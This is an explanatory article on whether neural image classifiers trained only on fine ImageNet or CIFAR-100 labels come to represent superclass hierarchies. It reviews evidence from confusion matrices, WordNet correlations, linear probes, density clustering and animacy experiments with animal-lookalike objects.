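# Whether neural networks learn superclass hierarchies from fine labels alone, and how training dynamics can show it

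## Fine labels, superclasses and what counts as learning a hierarchy

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, using some of the network's millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm goes through labelled pictures and adjusts the weights slightly at each step to raise the probability of the labelled class. ImageNet, the standard large dataset for this research, has 1,000 specific classes, such as "wire-haired fox terrier", "goldfish" and "castle". These specific classes are called fine labels. A superclass, such as "animal", is a group of fine classes that the network is not given in training. Terriers and goldfish are both animals, but the training data only identifies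 them by two different numbers. The question is whether a network trained this way still learns to group its classes into superclasses, and what would count as evidence that it does.

A picture's representation at a layer is the list of numbers that the layer produces for it, and a class mean is the average representation of all pictures in one fine class. The last layer produces the logits, one score per fine class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An epoch is one pass through the training pictures, and a full ImageNet run commonly takes a few hundred. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, so that researchers can later examine the network as it was at, say, epoch 5.

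### Why the labels contain no superclasses

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on a picture. The usual choice is cross-entropy with a one-hot target, a list with a 1 at the correct class and a 0 everywhere else. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, write it as −Σ *y* log *f*, where *y* is the target for a class, *f* is the predicted probability, and the sum runs over all classes. Since *y* is 0 for every class but the correct one, the loss equals −log *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the correct class. Suppose a network gives a picture of a husky a probability of 0.7 for "husky". The loss is about 0.36 whether the other 0.3 is assigned to "beagle" or to "motorcycle".

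Most people would call the second mistake worse. In *When Labels Have Structure*, Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026) therefore argue for a loss that builds a known taxonomy into both the target and the prediction. This loss raised accuracy in 15 of 18 pairings of network and dataset, with a mean gain of 4.66%. That is some reason to think that networks trained on fine labels do not learn all the information a taxonomy could provide, at least on the three fairly small datasets tested.

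If we shuffle the numbers assigned to the 1,000 classes and shuffle the network's output units in the same way, the ordinary loss on every picture stays exactly the same. The last layer normally starts from random weights drawn by the same rule for every class, so the shuffled training run is also exactly as probable as the original. Fine labels record which pictures share a name, but not how one name relates to another.

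Nor does the task require a hierarchy. A theorem in *Uncovering Semantic Hierarchies in Text-Attributed Graphs via Variational EM-based LLM-GNN Synergy* (2026) makes the point with simple geometry. For three or more classes, one can place a central point for each class so that every pair of points lies the same distance apart. If all examples sit close to their own class's point, the classes separate perfectly, and the distance between two examples reveals whether they share a class and nothing else. Terriers are then as far from spaniels as from trucks. (Networks trained for long enough drift towards a layout like this, a state called neural collapse.)

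Any hierarchy therefore has to come from the pictures, the network's architecture or the learning process. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) offers some evidence of what the pictures contribute, from an experiment that trained on coarse labels and looked for fine classes. It sorted the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset into 20 coarse groups, using either the dataset's official superclasses or random groups, and used only the groups as training labels. How clearly the fine classes within a group separated depended on how similar they were in meaning. The form of the labels can't explain that difference, because a coarse label is an arbitrary number in both cases. However, the evidence consists of two-dimensional plots of the last layer, which can exaggerate or hide gaps.

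### The two usual taxonomies

Testing for superclasses requires a list of them, and nearly all studies take theirs from one of two sources. A taxonomy here means a tree or graph that arranges fine classes under superclasses by the relation "is a", as in "a spitz is a dog" and "a dog is an animal". *Label Granularity Skew in Federated Learning with Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) gives a formal version in which the features of a parent class are those that all its child classes share. This definition is useful for assessing real taxonomies, because the classes in many of their groups share very few visual features.

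ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database of English that links sets of synonyms. In an "is a" pair, the more general term is the hypernym and the more specific one is the hyponym. Malashin and colleagues found 522 ImageNet classes under artefacts and 398 under animals at the top of a simplified WordNet tree. They merged the remaining 80, which were spread across plants, fungi, people, geological formations, natural objects and a miscellaneous category, into a single group of "others".

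CIFAR-100 is smaller and tidier. It has 100 classes of 600 images each, all 32 pixels square, and its makers grouped the classes into 20 superclasses of five. The grouping follows no single principle. Some superclasses are biological (insects, reptiles), some go by size ("medium-sized mammals"), and one, "large man-made outdoor things", includes both roads and castles. "Vehicles 1" contains the bicycle, bus, motorcycle, pickup truck and train, and "Vehicles 2" contains the lawn-mower, rocket, streetcar, tank and tractor. By this scheme, a network that confuses a streetcar with a train makes an error between superclasses, while one that confuses a streetcar with a rocket makes an error within a superclass. Krizhevsky acknowledges on the dataset's web page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, that mushrooms are not really fruit or vegetables and that bears are not really carnivores.

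Some WordNet superclasses group animals by how people use them rather than by biology. When Malashin and colleagues split the 398 animals one level further down, they got 207 chordates (roughly, the vertebrates), 123 domestic animals, 61 invertebrates and 7 game birds. Dogs and game birds are also vertebrates, but WordNet puts them on separate branches because English has words for what people do with animals. At this level, a husky and a wolf therefore fall into different superclasses. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, attribute such problems to WordNet being a hierarchy of word meanings rather than objects. For example, it classes both an umbrella and a roof as "coverings". The subtree under "dog" is 25 times larger than the one under "cat", so depth in the tree is a poor guide to how specific a class is, and some nodes have several parents. They rebuilt the hierarchy by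 hand around visual characteristics, and human annotators then sorted pictures into its groups more accurately than into groups taken from WordNet.

In *Making Better Mistakes* (2019), Bertinetto and colleagues pruned the WordNet graph to a tree and found bubbles and traffic lights listed under abstract concepts. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) corrects an entry that puts the indigo bunting under finches, though it belongs to the cardinal family, and another that separates "tusker" from "elephant". *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) is the most critical. It calls positions in WordNet "fundamentally unsuitable" for good groupings and replaces them with groups based on visual and semantic similarity. One of these groups combines sharks with aquatic mammals, which CIFAR-100 keeps separate. Such groups suit error analysis, but they would be a poor test of whether a network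 has learned anything beyond visual resemblance, since they are partly based on it.

A mismatch between a network and a taxonomy can come from a flaw in the taxonomy. In *From Logits to Hierarchies*, Palumbo, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024) built a tree of classes from the logits of an ImageNet classifier. The tree placed the bustard among the game birds, as common definitions do, while WordNet places it among the wading birds.

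Many of the fine labels are also wrong or incomplete. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation set, the held-out pictures on which researchers measure accuracy. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect and found that a third of the pictures show objects from more than one class. One picture labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, so a network that correctly answers "sidewinder" appears to have made a sensible mistake among snakes. Another picture, labelled "computer mouse", also shows a keyboard, a desk and a sweatshirt. The answer "sweatshirt" would count as an error between WordNet superclasses, although the network need not have confused a mouse with clothing.

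An imperfect taxonomy is still usable if it is compared with a control. The standard control is a size-matched random grouping, which has the same number and sizes of superclasses but assigns classes to them at random. For ImageNet, this means three random groups of 522, 398 and 80 classes. If the real grouping scores higher than the random one, group sizes cannot explain the difference.

*Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) reports a comparison of this type on CIFAR-100, using 1,000 shuffled versions of the official tree. It measured how the training signal divides between distinguishing superclasses and distinguishing the classes within them. The true tree differed clearly from the shuffled ones in a trained network with 80.4% accuracy (p < 0.001), but not in the same kind of network with random weights (p = 0.73). Architecture alone therefore did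 not produce the grouping in this case, although it may well influence what the network learns during training.

### Four claims that need separate tests

"The network has learned the hierarchy" can mean at least four things, and papers slide between them easily.

It can mean that errors stay inside superclasses: the network mistakes a terrier for another dog more often than for a truck. To check this, one replaces each predicted fine class by its superclass and scores the result. A ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, picked the right fine class for 79% of validation pictures in the experiments of Malashin and colleagues. It landed in the right one of the three large superclasses for 97.7%, against 87.6% for the size-matched random groups. Out of 21 wrong answers in every hundred, in other words, almost 19 stayed within the real superclass and fewer than 9 within the random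 one. (Some wrong answers fall into the right group by luck under any grouping, which is why the second figure is not zero.)

The phrase can also mean that representations cluster by superclass, so that the class means of dog breeds lie nearer to one another than to those of trucks. One can test this by measuring those distances, without looking at the network's errors. The groups are often recognisable but not taxonomic. The tree that Palumbo and colleagues drew from logits separates organisms from artefacts quite well, but it puts dogsleds, bobsleds and snowmobiles in the organism branch beside the malamute and the Siberian husky, with which they seem to have snow in common.

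A separate claim concerns the order of learning: the network learns to separate superclasses before it learns to separate the classes inside them. This is called coarse-to-fine learning, and Malashin and colleagues named it hypernym bias. Testing it requires checkpoints from training, because the order cannot be determined from a finished network, however well its errors or distances match WordNet. The test also has to account for the fact that sorting images into three classes is inherently easier than sorting them into a thousand.

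Finally, pictures of one superclass may depend on the same weights. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, study this by making many small changes to a trained network's weights while keeping its overall loss low. If the losses on two pictures rise and fall together, the two pictures probably depend on some of the same weights. The loss kernel is the table of covariances between the losses for all pairs of pictures. For 10,000 ImageNet pictures and Inception-v1, a map drawn from the kernel separated animals from objects, with dogs, birds and insects in their own regions. An untrained network showed no coherent structure. But the pictures most strongly coupled to a picture of a fluffy fur coat included fluffy animals, which belong to a different superclass. Adam and colleagues caution that the kernel measures correlation, not causation, so it can only suggest that two pictures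 depend on the same weights.

During training, support for one of these claims can grow while support for another weakens. Malashin and colleagues compared distances between classes in the network's features with distances in the WordNet graph. In the top layers, the correlation rose quickly over the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. Superclass accuracy, the share of predictions that fall within the right superclass, kept rising slowly until the end. Whether the hierarchy appears to strengthen or fade in the second half of training therefore depends on which measure is used.

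Other combinations are possible. A network that makes no errors never confuses classes within a superclass, but its class means may still cluster by superclass. A network may also use the same fur-sensitive weights to recognise coats and dogs without ever confusing the two.

### Parts and layers are different hierarchies

Writing about neural networks also uses "hierarchy" for two other things. One is the relation of part to whole. A wheel is part of a car, but not a kind of car, and WordNet records the two relations separately. A network could recognise cars by first detecting wheels and windows without representing cars as more similar to trucks than to teapots. But trucks have wheels too, and shared parts are one plausible reason why the members of a superclass end up with similar representations.

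The other is the order of the layers. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) examined how images group together at successive depths of a trained 152-layer network. At layer 34 they formed a single cloud. By layer 97 there were two concentrations, one of animals and one of objects, and the fine classes emerged only around layer 140. This coarse-to-fine sequence runs through the layers of a finished network and occurs every time the network classifies an image, whereas coarse-to-fine learning occurs across epochs. Doimo also found coarse-to-fine learning, in a separate analysis that followed the logits during training.

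The early layers of a network settle sooner in training than the late ones, so if early layers were enough to recognise superclasses, that alone would make the network learn superclasses first. Malashin and colleagues tested whether they are enough using linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the representation at one layer while the network itself stays fixed. No intermediate layer matched the higher layers at recognising superclasses in any experiment. This is consistent with Doimo's result, because layer 97 of 152 is well past the middle, and two visible concentrations of pictures fall far short of 97% accuracy. The early layers settling first is therefore not enough to explain why a network learns animals and artefacts first.

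## Superclass structure in a trained network's errors and representations

The easiest evidence to collect from a finished network is its mistakes, since these require only its answers on held-out pictures. Researchers arrange the answers in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one type of mistake. Here is a matrix with invented numbers for a network with four classes and 100 test pictures of each:

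| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted car | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 84 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | 11 | 86 | 1 | 2 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 90 | 8 |
| truck | 1 | 3 | 10 | 86 |

Of the network's 54 mistakes, 42 (78%) confuse the two animals with each other or the two vehicles with each other. If mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, only a third would be of this kind, because each class has three possible wrong answers and one of them is in the same superclass. The 42 mistakes form two square blocks along the diagonal because the table lists the animals first and then the vehicles. In the order cat, car, dog, truck, the numbers would be the same but the blocks would disappear.

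### Confusions among 1,000 classes

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) examined public convolutional ImageNet classifiers. They reordered each confusion matrix to put similar classes next to each other. Two large blocks appeared, one of natural objects such as plants and animals and one of artefacts, and together they contained more than 98% of all mistakes. Most of the confusions within them fell into smaller blocks. Ordering the classes by WordNet gave the same grouping.

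With about half of the classes in each block, evenly spread mistakes would fall inside the blocks about half of the time, so 98% is far above chance. Still, it probably overstates how closely mistakes follow WordNet's hierarchy. The ResNet-50 of Malashin and colleagues was far more accurate than the networks of 2017, yet only about 89% of its mistakes stayed within artefacts, animals or "others". Part of the gap comes from the different groupings, because confusing a mushroom with a snail crosses a boundary in their scheme but stays among natural objects in the older one. The reordering may explain some of the rest. If an algorithm orders classes by how the network confuses them, it puts each class beside the ones it is most often confused with, wherever WordNet places them. The blocks then partly fit the mistakes they are supposed to explain. One could avoid this by choosing the order on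 half of the pictures and counting mistakes on the other half.

Mistakes outside the blocks often come from how the classes are defined. ImageNet contains both "missile" and "projectile, missile", which mean the same thing but are on different WordNet branches. Other pairs consist of a part and a whole, such as "monitor" and "desktop computer". Alsallakh and colleagues found problems of this sort in about 5% of the classes.

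A bigger limitation is that good networks make too few mistakes. At 79% accuracy, a network makes about 10,500 mistakes on the 50,000 validation pictures, but 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, so at least 97% of the pairs have no confusions. The matrix usually can't show whether terriers are closer to goldfish or to trucks, because the network confuses them with neither.

### Trees from mistakes, logits and weights

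A tree can represent groups within groups. The usual way to build one is agglomerative clustering, which starts with every class on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. For the four classes above, we can measure the similarity between two classes by averaging the number of errors in each direction. The network classifies 13 cats as dogs and 11 dogs as cats, so the similarity between cat and dog is 12. It is 9 for car and truck, 2.5 for dog and truck, 1.5 for cat and truck, and 1 for car and either animal.

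The algorithm merges cat and dog first, at a similarity of 12. It then averages their similarities to the remaining classes, which gives 1 for car and 2 for truck. Car and truck are more similar to each other than to the merged pair, so they merge next, at 9. The last merge joins the animals to the vehicles at 1.5, the average of the four cross pairs. The tree has an animal branch and a vehicle branch, and the drop in similarity from 9 to 1.5 is evidence that they are well separated.

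Logits are useful even when a network makes few mistakes, because even a correctly classified picture has a score for every class. At each step, the algorithm of Palumbo and colleagues picks the group of classes with the lowest total predicted probability. It removes those classes from the softmax and recomputes the probabilities for the pictures that the network had assigned to the group. If "cat" were removed, for example, most cat pictures would go to "dog". The algorithm then sums the new probabilities for each remaining class, averages these sums over the classes in each other group, and merges the original group with the one that has the highest average. Building a tree of 1,000 classes takes 999 merges and about half a minute of computing.

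Palumbo and colleagues applied this to InternImage, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet's fine labels. The resulting tree separated organisms from artefacts and placed 58 of the 60 bird classes in a single subtree. One of that subtree's two main branches held nearly all the aquatic birds, along with clusters of parrots and birds of prey, and the other held songbirds and game birds. The peacock ended up among the parrots. This is good evidence of some structure well below the level of animals and artefacts. But they judged the ImageNet tree by eye, without scoring it against WordNet or a random control, so it is hard to know how much of the 1,000-class tree is as orderly as the bird subtree.

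A tree can also be built from the last layer's weights, without any pictures. This layer has one weight vector per class and computes the class's logit as the dot product of that vector and the picture's representation, plus a constant. Two classes with similar vectors get similar logits on every picture. For their neural-backed decision trees, Alvin Wan and colleagues (2020) clustered these vectors into a tree and gave each branching point the average of the vectors below it. The classifier moves a picture down the tree by comparing its representation with these averages. They also trained the network further with a loss on the tree's decisions, so the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence about the hierarchy the network had learned before that extra training.

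### Comparing distances with WordNet

A more quantitative method than inspecting a tree is to correlate the distance between every two class means with the distance between the same two classes in a taxonomy. The taxonomic distance can be the number of steps between the classes in WordNet. A common alternative is Wu and Palmer's similarity, 2*N*/(*N*₁ + *N*₂), where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the depths of the two classes below the root and *N* is the depth of their most specific common ancestor. Two classes at depth 8 have a similarity of 12/16, or 0.75, if that ancestor is at depth 6, and 0.25 if it is at depth 2.

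Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, used this measure on AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012. They averaged the last layer's output over the validation pictures of each class and took the correlation between two classes' averages as their similarity. Similarity ranged from 0.99 for toy poodle and miniature poodle to −0.62 for snail and fur coat. These similarities correlated with WordNet at 0.56 over all classes, 0.70 among living things and 0.41 among artefacts.

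A correlation of 0.56 means that WordNet accounts for about 31% of the variation in the network's similarities. That is substantial for a network that was never given WordNet, but most of the variation remains unexplained. When Huang and colleagues compared AlexNet, two VGG networks and three ResNets, the similarities correlated above 0.89 between networks, much more strongly than with WordNet, so much of the rest isn't noise. Visual similarity is an obvious candidate for what these quite different networks share.

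Huang and colleagues also tested whether classes group together because their objects appear in the same scenes. They whited out everything outside the box around a single object and trained a new AlexNet on these pictures. Its class similarities correlated at 0.83 with the original network's, so shared scenery can't be the main source of the structure, although it may explain cases such as the huskies and dogsleds.

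In the same study, Huang and colleagues also trained AlexNets on only two superclasses (living things and artefacts) or on 19 intermediate ones, and compared a late layer with that of a network trained on 1,000 classes. The similarities correlated at 0.65 for the network trained on two superclasses and 0.89 for the one trained on 19, and the structure was coarser in the networks with coarser labels. Fine labels seem to matter more for the structure inside superclasses than for the broad split.

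#### Why class pairs are not independent

Significance tests for these correlations need to account for dependence between pairs of classes. Each of the thousand classes belongs to 999 pairs, so if goldfish pictures share an orange tint that shifts their class mean, all 999 distances from "goldfish" change together. The distances also constrain one another. If terriers are close to spaniels and spaniels are close to poodles, terriers can't be very far from poodles. A test that treated all 499,500 pairs as independent observations would count a correlation as small as 0.003 as significant.

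The Mantel test, a permutation test, takes this into account. We keep the network's distances fixed, randomly reassign the class names, and recalculate the correlation with the taxonomy. Each set of distances stays together under its new name, so shuffling preserves the dependence between pairs. With 999 shuffles, for example, the p-value is the fraction of the 1,000 arrangements, including the true one, whose correlation is at least as high as the true one's.

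In the four-class example, if we give each pair a 1 when both classes share a superclass and a 0 otherwise, the correlation with the confusion rates is 0.97. A textbook test that wrongly treats the six pairs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.001. But there are only three ways to divide four classes into two pairs, so randomly reassigning the class names gives the true division a third of the time. The correct p-value is therefore 1/3, and four classes are too few for a significant result, however closely the confusions follow the superclasses.

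With 1,000 classes, there are practically unlimited ways to shuffle the class names, and a correlation of 0.56 would almost certainly pass a test based on such shuffles. Huang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the correlation, but the only permutation they describe concerns the variance of the similarities. Shuffling class names can't change that variance, because the matrix still contains the same numbers, so they must have randomised something else. Their permutation shows that the similarities vary more than expected by chance, but it doesn't test whether they match WordNet.

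Passing the test with WordNet would show only that names and distances are related, and the split between animals and artefacts could be enough to produce that result. Shuffling names only within each superclass would test for finer structure. Huang and colleagues did not do this, but they calculated correlations inside 19 groups such as birds and devices. The average correlation after training was about 0.38, which suggests that the agreement with WordNet continues inside the superclasses but is weaker there.

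Small differences between correlations warrant more caution than the correlations themselves. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues built a graph linking neurons and output classes by how strongly their activations correlate, then used it to make a vector for each class. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the similarity of these vectors correlated with WordNet at 0.43 or 0.54, depending on how the vectors were made. A version trained to learn the taxonomy scored 0.48 and 0.61 with the same two methods. Changing the method shifted the original network's result by 0.11, while teaching the network the taxonomy raised the scores by only 0.05 and 0.07. On CIFAR-100 the correlations were lower, from 0.09 to 0.36.

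### Where in the network the superclasses appear

Alsallakh and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer and concluded that early layers separate high-level groups almost as well as the output layer does, while the fine classes need deeper layers. They give no accuracies for this claim, and the accuracies that Malashin and colleagues report suggest otherwise.

The table below combines their results for the successive stages of two ResNets. For the probes, they trained logistic regression on the 1,000 fine labels, using ten pictures per class, and then grouped the predictions into artefacts, animals and others. For the correlations with WordNet, they first compressed the representations to ten dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together.

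| Stage of the network | Superclass accuracy of probe (ResNet-18) | WordNet correlation, class means (ResNet-50) | WordNet correlation, single pictures (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.2% | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 79.6% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 87.7% | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 4 (just before the logits) | 95.5% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Logits | 95.8% | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The first stage's probe gets the superclass wrong for 27% of the pictures. Always answering "artefact" would be wrong for 48%, so even the first stage contains some information about superclasses. But the probe at the logits is wrong for only 4%, so the first stage does not do "almost as well". Malashin and colleagues checked whether training the probes on fine labels put the early layers at a disadvantage. They trained probes directly on the three superclasses, and these did slightly worse at every stage.

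The correlations differ somewhat from the probe results, because the class means match WordNet as well at stage 3 as at the logits. Averaging over many pictures cancels out their individual differences. At stage 3 the average terrier is already in about the right place relative to the average spaniel, but individual terriers are still widely scattered, so a probe that classifies single pictures makes more errors.

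The disagreement may be partly about what counts as early. Alsallakh and colleagues worked mainly with AlexNet, where the third of eight layers is already well into the network. Huang and colleagues measured the correlation with WordNet in AlexNet's five convolutional layers as 0.21, 0.15, 0.41, 0.51 and 0.53. The large rise comes at layer 3, so the claim is better supported for the middle of AlexNet than for its first two layers. Their networks with two or 19 superclasses also had nearly the same class similarities as the 1,000-class network in the first four layers (above 0.89) and diverged only after that, so the structure in those layers seems to depend little on which labels the network learns.

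Other results from Alsallakh and colleagues also count against the idea that very early layers separate superclasses. In GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, no neuron in the first module they examined responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, while some in the sixth module did. They also built a version of AlexNet with extra branches that trained its convolutional layers on broad groups, starting with three groups at the first layer. Its error rate fell from 42.6% to 34.3%. If the early layers had already separated the groups almost perfectly, this training should have helped little. They credit the whole improvement to the hierarchy, but extra branches can help early layers learn however the classes are grouped. They would have needed a comparison with random groups to separate the two effects.

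Doimo trained probes on a larger set of 75,000 pictures from 300 classes. In a ResNet-152, accuracy on animals versus objects stopped improving around layer 124, while accuracy on the fine classes rose until layer 151. In a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, the corresponding points were about block 11 and block 18 of 24. Superclasses become available before fine classes, as Alsallakh and colleagues thought, but in the ResNet superclass accuracy levels off only four fifths of the way through the network.

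The transformer result is harder to reconcile with that of Malashin and colleagues, who found that no intermediate layer in their own transformer was comparable to the top one. Their network was less accurate (75.6% against 85%), they trained their probes on far fewer pictures, and they used three superclasses instead of two. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

#### Density peaks

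A probe uses labels to search for a boundary between animals and objects, and it can find one even where the pictures form no visible clusters. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) searched for clusters without using labels, then used the labels to see what each cluster contained. They used 90,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 from each of 300 classes.

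For each layer, they estimated how densely the pictures lie around each point from the distance to its 30th nearest neighbour. A point with a higher density than its neighbours is a peak, and every other picture joins the peak it reaches by moving repeatedly to the nearest point of higher density. The saddle between two peaks is the densest point on their border. If a peak is not significantly denser than the saddle, the method merges it with the neighbouring peak, which removes peaks that are probably random fluctuations.

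In the ResNet-152, the animal and artefact concentrations at layer 97 were two such peaks, and they still held 97% of the pictures at layer 142. Doimo and colleagues compared the peaks with the true groups using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of pictures belongs together. A random match scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For animals and artefacts, the index reached 0.22. Two peaks of equal size would get this score if one were about 73% animals and the other about 73% artefacts, so the "animal" and "artefact" peaks are quite mixed.

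After layer 142 the two peaks broke up quickly. The index for the 300 fine classes rose from 0 to 0.55, and the share of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class went from 10% to 72%. Some of the intermediate peaks held related classes, such as several dog breeds or the beach wagon, convertible and minivan. The index for animals and artefacts fell back to 0, although the network still distinguished them. At the output, most animal peaks lay on one side and most artefact peaks on the other. The index fell because it penalises splitting animals into many peaks, even if each peak contains only animals.

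Doimo also found the late, sudden change in AlexNet and VGG19, but the vision transformer developed its peaks gradually from the middle of the network. Around block 7, a cluster of 7,000 pictures (80% animals) and another of 11,000 (90% animals) had separated from the rest, while another 40,000 pictures remained in one large mixture of animals and objects.

### What a clustering algorithm proves

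Agglomerative clustering returns a tree for any input. Suppose the four-class network confused every pair of classes about equally often, with similarities between 3.8 and 4.2. If cat and truck had a similarity of 4.2, the algorithm would merge them first and still build a complete tree. The merge heights would reveal the problem because they would all be close to 4. But the algorithm of Palumbo and colleagues returns a list of merges without heights, so readers can't tell a deep division from a trivial one using the tree alone.

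The density method is more demanding, since it can return a single cluster, as it did at layer 34 of the ResNet-152. But a statistically reliable cluster may have nothing to do with superclasses. Doimo and colleagues also ran the method on the raw pictures and again found two large peaks, which roughly separated light pictures from dark ones. In a later analysis of a ResNet-152 with random weights, Doimo found 50 to 100 peaks at every layer examined. The number of peaks also depends on the settings. With a method that adapts the number of neighbours to each point, the raw pictures had 49 peaks instead of four.

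So the existence of clusters proves very little until they are compared with a taxonomy that wasn't used to make them. Horta and colleagues clustered their class vectors with several distance measures and five merging rules, matched the clusters to WordNet categories, and scored how many "is a" relations the resulting tree got right. They report the best score for each model, which makes the trees look better than a single attempt would. But they did the same for a VGG-16 with random weights, and it scored lowest on CIFAR-100, so architecture alone doesn't explain these trees.

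Besides networks with random weights, networks trained on pictures without labels are a useful comparison. Doimo examined Image GPT, a model that learns to generate pictures without class labels. Around its 20th layer, 35% of a picture's nearest neighbours belonged to the same fine class, about the same as at the output of AlexNet (37%). Most of its medium-sized clusters consisted of more than 95% animals or more than 95% objects. On CIFAR-100, Palumbo and colleagues built a tree from a model that sorts pictures into clusters without labels, and it largely reproduced the 20 official superclasses. However, it grouped whales and dolphins with fish, placed snakes next to worms, and put otters, beavers and seals with the land mammals. Fine labels are evidently not necessary for groupings like these, and the exceptions seem to reflect similarities in body shape.

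## Whether living and non-living things are separated by meaning or by appearance

The split between animals and artefacts has turned up in confusions, in trees built from logits and in density peaks. This is good evidence that these networks separate pictures of animals from pictures of artefacts, even if some of the groups are quite mixed. To have learned the category of living things, the networks must also group things by whether they are alive. That is much harder to support, because the animals in ImageNet share more than being alive. Many have fur, most have curved outlines and a face, and people usually photograph them outdoors. Artefacts more often have straight edges and hard surfaces, and stand indoors. A network that grouped pictures by these features alone would produce nearly the same two groups.

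A classifier receives only pixels and labels and can't check whether something is alive, so "grouping by meaning" needs a definition that an experiment can test. The usual approach is to change how a thing looks without changing what it is, then see where its representation ends up. For example, the representation of a cow-shaped mug should stay near those of other mugs if the network groups things by what they are, but move towards those of cows if it groups them by whether they look like animals.

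### Living, animate and animal-looking

*Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* lists five properties that researchers have studied under the name of animacy: being alive, looking like an animal, being able to move, having agency and being unpredictable. A cow has all five, so pictures of cows can't show which of them a network responds to. Other things separate at least some of them:

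| | Alive | Moves by itself | Looks like an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | yes | yes | yes |
| oak tree, mushroom | yes | no | no |
| robot vacuum cleaner | no | yes | no |
| cow-shaped mug, teddy bear | no | no | yes |
| ordinary mug | no | no | no |

Plants and fungi are the obvious test of whether a network has learned a category of living things, but ImageNet has few of them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report a relevant case in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, published in *Nature* in 2025. In a vision transformer trained as a classifier, pictures of lizards lay close to some plants and fruits, which the researchers attribute to similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A category of living things would also have put the lizard pictures near other animals, but they moved there only after further training on human judgements.

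Most of the controlled experiments compare animals with everything else, so they test for a category of animals rather than one of living things. In one of them, the "non-animal" pictures include a squash, which comes from a living plant.

Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, trained a linear classifier to separate animate from inanimate things using the final layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They used a picture's distance from the classifier's boundary to measure how easily it can be recognised as an animal by sight. This measure and people's ratings of agency explained separate parts of how the human visual cortex responds to different animals. A network can therefore detect animals well without representing everything about them that the human brain does.

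### Cow-shaped mugs

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, used 27 pictures in nine sets of three. Each set showed an animal, an ordinary object and a "lookalike", an object of the same kind made to resemble the animal. One set, for example, was a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. They fed the pictures to VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, both trained on ImageNet's fine labels, and measured how much the output vectors differed for every pair of pictures.

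They then compared these distances with two idealised patterns. In the animacy pattern, lookalikes are similar to ordinary objects and different from animals, while in the appearance pattern the reverse is true. The two patterns are almost uncorrelated (0.07), so a network can match one without matching the other. The distances in both networks matched the animacy pattern and showed no relation to the appearance pattern.

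In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 99 pictures and differently trained versions of AlexNet. The table gives the correlations from both studies. The "people" row comes from volunteers who arranged the original 27 pictures on a screen by similarity.

| Network or observer | Lookalikes grouped with objects | Lookalikes grouped with animals |
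|---|---|---|
| People (27 pictures) | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 (27 pictures) | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet (27 pictures) | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet labels | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet, pictures with altered textures | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet, more everyday categories (Ecoset) | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet, further trained on animals versus objects | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| AlexNet, further trained with lookalikes counted as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
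| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 0.37 | 0.36 |

These results are strong evidence against the simplest visual explanation, that networks group animals together because they have eyes, legs and tails. Even a version of AlexNet trained further to recognise faces and bodies still grouped the lookalikes with objects. The human visual cortex does the opposite. In brain scans, Bracci and colleagues found that a high-level visual area responded to a cow-shaped mug more as it did to a cow than as it did to an ordinary mug, even while volunteers were reporting that the cow-shaped mug was not a living animal. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, found that the brain's initial response to such objects already resembles its response to animals.

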